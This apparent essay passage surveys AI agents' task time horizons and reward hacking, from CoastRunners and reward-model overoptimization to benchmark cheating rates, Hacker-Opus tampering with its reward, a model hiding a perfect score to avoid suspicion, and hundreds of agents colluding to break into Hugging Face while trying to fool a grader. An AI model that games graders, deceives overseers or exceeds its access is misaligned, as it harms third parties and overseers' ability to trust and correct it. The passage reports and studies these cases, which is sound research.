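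*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure of how far such agents can get on their own. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

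METR pays professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and people review any run that may have earned its score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

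$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta\,(\log_2 t \,-\, \log_2 h)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, $h$ was about 137 minutes. If $\beta$ were 0.6, GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 28 minutes, roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, and 25% of the time on tasks of eight hours.

The curve hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore doesn't mean that it has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task.

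The 50% horizon has grown quickly:

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The last value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports The Information's account of METR's latest results. That account put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew more than 17-fold in the 15 months between the first and last rows, a doubling time of a little under four months.

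Even people who study these trends professionally expected slower progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. In early March, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), after Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the record in two and a half months.

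The individual values are much less certain than the trend. Opus 4.6 did so well that few tasks could test its limits, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a larger set with much longer and more open-ended tasks, but the human completion times for many of the longest are only estimates.

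The human times are a weak point in general. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable, because professionals differ so much in speed. A systematic error as large as that difference would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR also counts only the people who finished a task, and including those who failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

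Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need. It found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than going from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve than it looked, but this can't explain the growth since GPT-5, which began well above 30 minutes.

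The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it is harder to estimate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. That figure is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured by running agents on tasks. It also looks high next to a 50% horizon of one work week (40 hours), which would correspond to an 80% horizon of about eight hours under the slope assumed for GPT-5 above.

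### Work without an answer key

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cited the extrapolated figure of 26.7 hours to dispute it. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI, Naam calculates that the figure is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, also at 80% success. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

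Part of the gap probably comes from requests that no agent could have fulfilled, an objection Naam's article discusses. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible or hopelessly unclear. The agent then has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve above, that makes the 80% horizon about a fifth as long, even though the agent's ability is the same. This correction would be large but would still leave most of the 33-fold gap. METR points out that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with full instructions and a clear test of success. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

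Using a computer through its screen has gone from a demonstration to a useful skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14.9% came from an older set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable. Astra still leaves more than a quarter of these tasks in everyday software unfinished.

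Models have done worse on tasks that depend on judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't check the answers to either task the way it can test code.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models directly by giving them its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

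Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a main finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, but it packed in so much information that the chart was hard to read.

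In the November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, so the index is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can take over a particular person's work.

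Results are very different in games, where the rules determine who has won. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty in six months.

The roboticists' third objection, that learning machines could not become competent in an open environment, no longer holds for software. An agent that can finish a week-long programming task in a codebase it has never seen is competent in any ordinary sense. The objection still partly applies to work that depends on taste, context or a sense of what matters. It applies more strongly to physical work, since pretraining on text gave SayCan's robot a plan but no new movements. The range of office tasks that agents can do is also still growing. Epoch had to drop a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced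 an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues write that the institute now partly automates that step.

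## Whether trained agents pursue the score or the task

In software, the best agents now meet three of the four requirements for the feared machine. The fourth is that they keep raising the score even when doing so no longer serves the purpose. Trained systems did this in games and simulations years before anyone connected a language model to a company's computers.

### A boat and a robot hand

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players try to finish the course ahead of the others, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the game to test racing agents, assuming that a high score meant good racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon with three reappearing targets and learned to circle there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats,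 went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of reward shaping gone wrong. Shaping doesn't change which behavior is best if every position has a fixed value $\Phi$ and the learner receives only the change in that value. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

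$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A boat that moves from a position worth 10 points to one worth 30 gains 20 points and loses them when it returns, so a full circle earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets, however, gave points again on every lap.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from going in circles. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a way to train agents from such feedback. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, a network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. This worked on many tasks, but one simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging the clips saw a flat image and could not judge depth. The researchers solved this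 particular problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

Hibbard and Loosemore expected a machine that understood people to act on that understanding. Neither case settles whether they were right, because neither system understood the purpose of its task. Training strengthened whatever scored well, without teaching the boat's network what a race is for or the hand's network what a person behind a camera wants to know.

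### How the true score falls while the measured one rises

Researchers have used language models to measure how far a proxy can be optimized before it stops helping. The usual proxy is a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also wanted to track true quality, but asking people about every answer would have cost too much. They used one large reward model, with 6 billion adjustable weights, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to imitate its choices. They then optimized a language model's answers for a small model's score and checked the results with the large one.

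The simplest way to improve the answers is best-of-$n$ selection. The language model writes $n$ answers to the same question, and the program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. A larger $n$ means harder selection. To measure how far selection has moved the output from what the language model would ordinarily write, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it depends only on $n$, and they took its square root as the distance $d$:

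$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

With one answer there is no selection and $d$ is 0. With a thousand answers, $d$ is about 2.4. The true score, as judged by the large model, followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ is how much true quality each unit of distance adds at first, and $b$ is how quickly that benefit wears off. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1, the true score is 0.9 at a distance of 1 and peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5. The small model's score keeps rising throughout, but at a distance of 10 the true score is back to zero, so the selected answers are no better than unselected ones.

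These values of $a$ and $b$ make the arithmetic easy, but reaching a distance of 5 by selection would take about 200 billion answers to each question. If $b$ were 0.25, the peak would come at a distance of 2, which takes only about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to a thousand answers, then tested it on as many as 60,000 ($d$ about 3.2), and the prediction held up. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\ln d$ replacing the $d$ inside the brackets, but both the improvement and the decline set in at much greater distances from the starting model.

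Ordinary measurement error doesn't explain the decline. Suppose the measured score is the true score plus random noise, both follow a bell curve, and they vary equally. An answer that measures 2 points above average is then truly 1 point above average, because half of the measured advantage is noise. The true score rises half as fast as the measured one, but it never falls. A fall in the true score requires a different kind of error, such as a type of answer that the reward model consistently overrates and that stronger selection picks more often.

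Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A penalty for moving far from the original model, which many developers use as a safeguard, had the same effect on true quality as stopping training sooner. For language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model, so the larger one didn't exploit the reward model's errors any faster, which is mildly reassuring. Some later methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

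In these experiments, the language model could exploit the reward model's mistakes but could not reach the reward model itself. An agent with access to a computer can often reach the program that grades it.

### Shortcuts in programming tasks

In one of METR's tests, an agent has to speed up a script that trains a language model while keeping the resulting weights almost the same. The grading program times the script and compares the new weights with a reference copy. An agent can get an excellent score by copying the reference weights and skipping the training. METR reported in June 2025 that models cheated on this task almost 100% of the time, according to the LessWrong post *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in scenarios adapted from work by METR and another group.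 OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to cheat.

That was the easiest of METR's tasks to cheat on. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems designed to catch cheating, GPT-5 cheated on only 0.7% of the problems with unambiguous instructions. On more complex tasks, METR found that GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that the agent was free to ignore, and many took it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of two DeepSeek models, one of which had been trained with reinforcement learning.

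| Model | Tasks | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Unambiguous programming problems | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | METR's software and research tasks | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tasks that require tools | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | The same tasks that require tools | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut | 51% to 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut | 67% to 71% |

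The ranges in the last two rows come from running each model in two scaffolds, which made no clear difference. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining such rates into one, because the tests differ in how easily an agent can reach the grading code, how many attempts it gets and what counts as cheating. The table therefore can't show that newer models cheat more. The DeepSeek rows are easier to compare because R1-Zero is V3 with reinforcement learning added. They suggest that this training made cheating much more common, but they cover only one family of models.

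The low rates also depend on how well researchers can spot a hack. When GPT-5 judged the runs, it missed about one hack in six in both *EvilGenie* and METR's study, and it wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs in the first and 4.6% in the second. If 20 runs in a thousand contained a hack, a judge with the error rates in METR's study would catch about 17 of them but also flag about 45 honest runs, so people would have to read every flagged run before trusting the total.

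The rates alone don't show whether the agents knew they were cheating. *BAITBENCH* used another model to read what the agents wrote in 681 runs that contained a hack. In 291 of them (43%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 (17%), it questioned whether the method was valid but still submitted the result. In 225 (33%), it mentioned only that the result might not carry over to new data. Rogero cites a separate finding that 72% of reward-hacking runs include an explicit justification, which often treats the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

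The skeptics can explain many of these runs, since an agent that reports its shortcut as a success may have misjudged what the user would accept, as a new employee might. The 113 runs in which the agent expressed doubts are harder for them to explain, because the agent could have completed the task honestly but took the shortcut anyway.

### What training on flawed tasks teaches

Reward hacking can lead a model to do worse things than cheat on programming tests. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive and to sabotage work, although nobody had trained it to do either. Strict instructions against cheating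 made this wider misbehavior more likely. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns both the particular trick and a general tendency to break rules.

That suggests a strange remedy called inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to teach the same lesson in advance. It first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. It then trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior.

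A model that has picked up bad habits and one that is trying to please its grader behave alike as long as the habits score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that followed its habits, or its developers' wishes, would have no reason to side with the grader in both cases.

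The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to saved versions of o3 from before its safety training. Earlier in reinforcement learning, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Late in the same training, the figures were 87% and 9%. Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing.

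The same pattern appeared even in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model became more likely to side with the grader during training, although the strength of the trend varied by test. The researchers also tested an open-weight model that someone else had trained to cheat, and it was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as the original model.

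This is close to the observation that could decide the old dispute. The late version of o3 often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and then did what it believed the grader wanted. The main reservation is that these results don't show how much of the tendency survived the safety training OpenAI gave o3 before releasing it. The test is also harder to run on newer models. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a choice between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user, but a model trying to please whoever was running the test would do the same.

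Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos that is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) then worked at close to full scale, training a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable. They considered this a plausible picture of an ordinary training run without much effort to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside computers to get an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack. Hacker-Opus also tampered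 with its own reward function and gave advice about making biological weapons when a grader seemed to want it.

But Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader or no way to raise the score through misconduct. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. Hutter and his co-authors had hoped to make a reward maximizer safe by having it care only about the current episode and sealing it in a room. Hacker-Opus also seems to have cared only about the current task, but it wasn't sealed in, and it attacked other people's computers because that could raise its score before the task ended.

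### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining this material.

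OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. Each was supposed to work alone, but on July 8 some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents had joined the exchange by July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

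Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in. They decided not to submit it because they had concluded from the published description of the test that a grader would read the records of their work and reject any proof obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the proof. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, including ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

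The attack grew out of that search. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 of the agents showed interest in the grader or its code. For about 60%, the main motive was learning how the grader worked, and for about 30%, it was finding solutions or other agents' records. The agents often had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and were just looking for something useful there.

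Many of the agents recognized that the attack was not part of the job. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope", but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours joined in. One agent refused, calling the activity malicious. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this manipulation. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

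This removes much of the reassurance that skeptics took from wireheading. In the imagined cases, such as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the machine could control its own signal directly and ignore the outside world. A modern agent's grader usually runs on a computer that the agent doesn't control. To influence the grader, the agent has to get into other machines, find out who runs them and avoid getting caught. The agents in this case looked in the wrong place. Hugging Face had nothing to do with their grading but still had to deal with the break-in.

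The agents in this episode also didn't behave like pure score-maximizers. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn about the grader. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then decided that "sacrifice" was rational because its prospects were already so poor. Others described their actions as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this. The group was pursuing a passing score, but many agents seem to have wanted to help the group as much as they wanted to pass.

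The investigators could not establish how training had produced the behavior, because that was outside the agreed scope. They also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and restricted. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and its readings tended to favor the agents under review. Early on July 12, many hours after the rush to join the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at once for reasons METR doesn't know, so nobody knows what they would have done next.

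OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators examined and could remove confidential details from their report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call the work independent when OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and could refuse them access next time. Others objected that it left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. These limits leave the causes uncertain, but they cast much less doubt on the basic account, because the agents described their aims in their own messages.

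Impossible tasks clearly encouraged the cheating, and one LessWrong commenter wanted to retire ExploitGym for that reason. The experiment proposed earlier to settle the dispute would give the agent an honest way to finish or give up. Many of these agents could not finish honestly, although nothing forced them to attack anyone. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking during training a plausible cause of the recent incidents, and Hacker-Opus did attack when they simulated this incident. Companies may not foresee such behavior. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the misconduct behind its models' security incidents would be. It has since added a test with no permitted solution.

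### Whether reward becomes the goal

Thorstad had criticized Alex Turner's proof about keeping options open. Turner also wrote the best-known argument that trained agents will not generally pursue reward. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* pointed out that reward during training strengthens whatever computation came just before it, and that the network need not represent reward at all. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's thoughts are mostly about trash then, so training strengthens thoughts about trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, because training has never rewarded thoughts about the button.

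This is close to Dmytry's argument about the robot that chalks prime numbers, and the same reply applies, that exploration would eventually lead the robot to the button. In the 2026 experiments, the model that became Hacker-Opus made no unauthorized attacks before its training on hackable tasks, although it had already learned a great deal about computers. After training had repeatedly rewarded cheating, it would tamper with its reward function. So Turner was right that an intelligent agent doesn't automatically want reward, but the reply holds when the shortcut is available during training.

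Unlike the trash robot, language models have also read about graders, tests and reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about the grader can come up early. This makes Turner's argument less reassuring. If guessing what the grader will reward leads to higher scores across thousands of unrelated tasks, training will strengthen the guessing. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward, and count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader change what it does. By that standard, late versions of o3 were more reward-seeking than early ones.

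Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's account of the boat and now runs Anthropic, raised a different objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He doubted that an AI model must pursue one narrow goal with total consistency. In Anthropic's experience, models have a range of humanlike motives and characters, picked up from their training text. Amodei still considered dangerous behavior a serious risk, partly because some of those characters could be bad.

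The break-in fits that description fairly well. Its agents got excited, felt bound by commitments, deferred to the group and occasionally refused on principle. Hacker-Opus, too, was ruthless toward graders but behaved well elsewhere. In most ordinary work, the model does the task. A shop owner who asks an agent to fix a shipping charge will usually get it fixed, and GPT-5 completed more than 97% of METR's runs without any hack that the reviewers could find.

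But a machine can meet the fourth requirement without a single lifelong goal. It only has to keep pursuing the score until the task ends, and tasks now last for days. Loosemore predicted that an intelligent machine would take its designers' protests as a sign that something had gone wrong. Several of the Hugging Face agents raised the same kind of protest in their own reasoning but carried on.

Paul Christiano, who helped find the robot hand's trick in 2017, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

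The evidence from 2026 supports that account of training, but there is much less evidence that gaming a grader leads to taking over. Qi and colleagues looked for a desire for reward beyond the current task and did not find it, and METR found only rare and weak signs that the Hugging Face agents were trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. But both results depend on researchers being able to recognize such motives in a model that may know they are looking. Agents can also start taking over other people's computers without wanting power for its own sake, as several hundred did in July because they thought it might help them pass a test.

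## What still limits agents that pursue the wrong target

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not find their grader there, and OpenAI could still shut them down. An agent that meets all four requirements for the feared machine may still do only limited damage if it makes too many mistakes, cannot act physically, or depends on someone else to pay for its computers. These limits applied at the end of 2026, but most protected homes and factories better than computer networks.

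### Reliability over long tasks

Suppose a job takes $n$ steps, an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the second agent's success rate falls to 37%, and the first succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models would inevitably go wrong as they wrote, because every token was another chance to leave the set of good answers.

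The formula assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes before they matter, its chance of finishing becomes

$$P = \big[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big]^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and corrects nine out of ten of its errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, so it finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time. This helps as much as making a tenth as many errors. The shop agent recovered from an error this way when a failed test exposed the second copy of the shipping rule.

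An agent can only fix mistakes it notices. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions. An agent that has misread its instructions will probably check its work against the same misreading and find nothing wrong.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure per minute of task. If so, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Such an agent would be good enough to write a draft that somebody will read, but not to run a payroll overnight.

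Results from 2026 were mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. By June, according to METR (2026), agents could complete tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark that would take people weeks. In these tasks, the agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. It can run the original and compare outputs, which is an unusually good way to find its mistakes. Epoch's office tasks lack such a check, which may help explain why no model met the standard for an employee in Hong's November test.

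METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, so this gap is closing quickly wherever a test can catch errors. Unreliability most limits an agent pursuing the wrong target when its plan has to work the first time. The agent can try again after writing faulty code, but if it alerts a security team, it may not get a second attempt, however good it is at checking its work.

Unreliability is less of a handicap for a large group of agents. About 700 agents joined the July attack. If each had an independent 1% chance of getting into a system, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one would succeed. Copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real figure would be lower, but the defenders would still have to stop every agent.

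### Physical action

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford-based project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its 2026 report names the creative industries, mathematics and software development as fields that AI is already transforming, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). Most of the work in those fields can be given to an AI system as a file. None of the report's 12 main takeaways mentions robots.

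Robots have improved a great deal since SayCan fetched sponges, though. On December 5, 2026, more than 100 teams gathered in Ma'anshan, China, for a robot contest whose slogan was roughly "no need to be perfect, just take part". The organizers had already tested the robots at working sites around the city, as Wang (2026) describes in *2026人形机器人与具身智能实景实训挑战赛开幕*. At the postal center, robots sorted mail at a peak of more than 1,100 items an hour. The fastest team delivered a parcel to a door in a housing estate in 2 minutes 19 seconds. In a 24-hour assembly trial that ended on December 4, robots fitted 489 back panels to televisions, about one every three minutes.

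Most of these are best results, so they show what the robots can do on a good run but not how often they fail. The sites also varied in how open they were. Parcels on a sorting line, for example, differ from one another but arrive in the same place and need the same few movements.

Dong's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* reports a July 2026 talk in which Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, put the company's success rate on an electronics production line at 99.99%. For a robot that could follow open-ended instructions in an unfamiliar place, Yao hoped for 70% to 80% on common tasks, and only after the industry had collected about 100 million hours of data. Recording that much would take one robot more than 11,000 years, or 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day about 500 days.

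Yao blamed the slow pace at which robots gain experience and the expense of their failures, much as Kober and colleagues had in 2013. Robots also have no equivalent of the text that language models learned from, since hardly anyone has recorded physical sensations such as the feel of gripping a wet plate. Yao estimated that robotics had less than a ten-thousandth of the data used to train the leading language models.

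Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that experts at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August judged AI for robots to be at least five years behind language models. That would put it no further along than language models were in 2021, after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT. Speakers at the July event expected a comparable breakthrough for robots in two to five years. Many of these people sell robots or the chips that train them, so they have reason to be optimistic about demand. Even so, their estimates leave a gap of years, while some gaps in software have closed in months.

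For now, the unreliability of robots limits what a misdirected agent can do with its own machines. A robot that succeeds at 75% of household chores would finish ten in a row only about 6% of the time, and it can't undo a broken window the way a programming agent can undo a bad edit. An agent also can't replace the people who keep its data center running, so one that wanted to operate for years would have a strong reason not to harm them. That reason would matter little to an agent that only wants to pass a test this afternoon.

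### Learning after release

A deployed language model's weights normally don't change while people use it. Whether an answer pleases or annoys the user, no reward makes the model more or less likely to give that kind of answer again. The Roomba's rules were similarly fixed, because they were stored in read-only memory.

A deployed agent with fixed weights that stumbles on a loophole doesn't learn to repeat it unless someone trains the agent on records of what it did. The imaginary robot vacuum learned to knock over plants because training turned a lucky accident into a habit. Fixed weights also let a developer test the same model that customers will use.

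These limits don't remove habits the model already has, such as guessing what a grader will reward. The model will carry those habits into every job, even if it never receives another reward. An agent can also learn within a single run, because everything it has read and done so far affects its next step.

Memory can extend this from one run to many. Developers often let an agent save notes to a file and read them at the start of the next job. The shop agent might record that the shipping rule appears in two places, which would save time later. It might also record that skipping the checkout test makes the job finish sooner, and the notes would pass that shortcut to every later run. The agents in the July attack similarly left messages for one another, so a discovery by one became available to more than a thousand without any change to their weights.

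Some products do keep training on their users' behavior. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor explained how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It gave an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence scores zero. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.75\,q - 0.25\,(1-q) = q - 0.25$$

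so the model does best by speaking up only when acceptance is more than 25% likely. Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day and could put out a new version and collect fresh data on it in about two hours.

The proxy there is user acceptance, which worried Armstrong in the dispute over tools and agents. Optimizing for it probably does little harm when the output is a line of code, because the programmer soon finds out whether the code runs. It caused more trouble in conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later concluded that the extra reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

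How fast this gap closes depends partly on what developers choose to do. Continuous updates can erase old skills, let hostile users teach a model bad habits, and make a safety test out of date within hours. But most large developers now release new models every few months and can use records of how people used the last one. This lets the model learn from its users after a delay, while the company decides what it should learn. Companies can also slow down. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026.

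### Scores for work that no program can check

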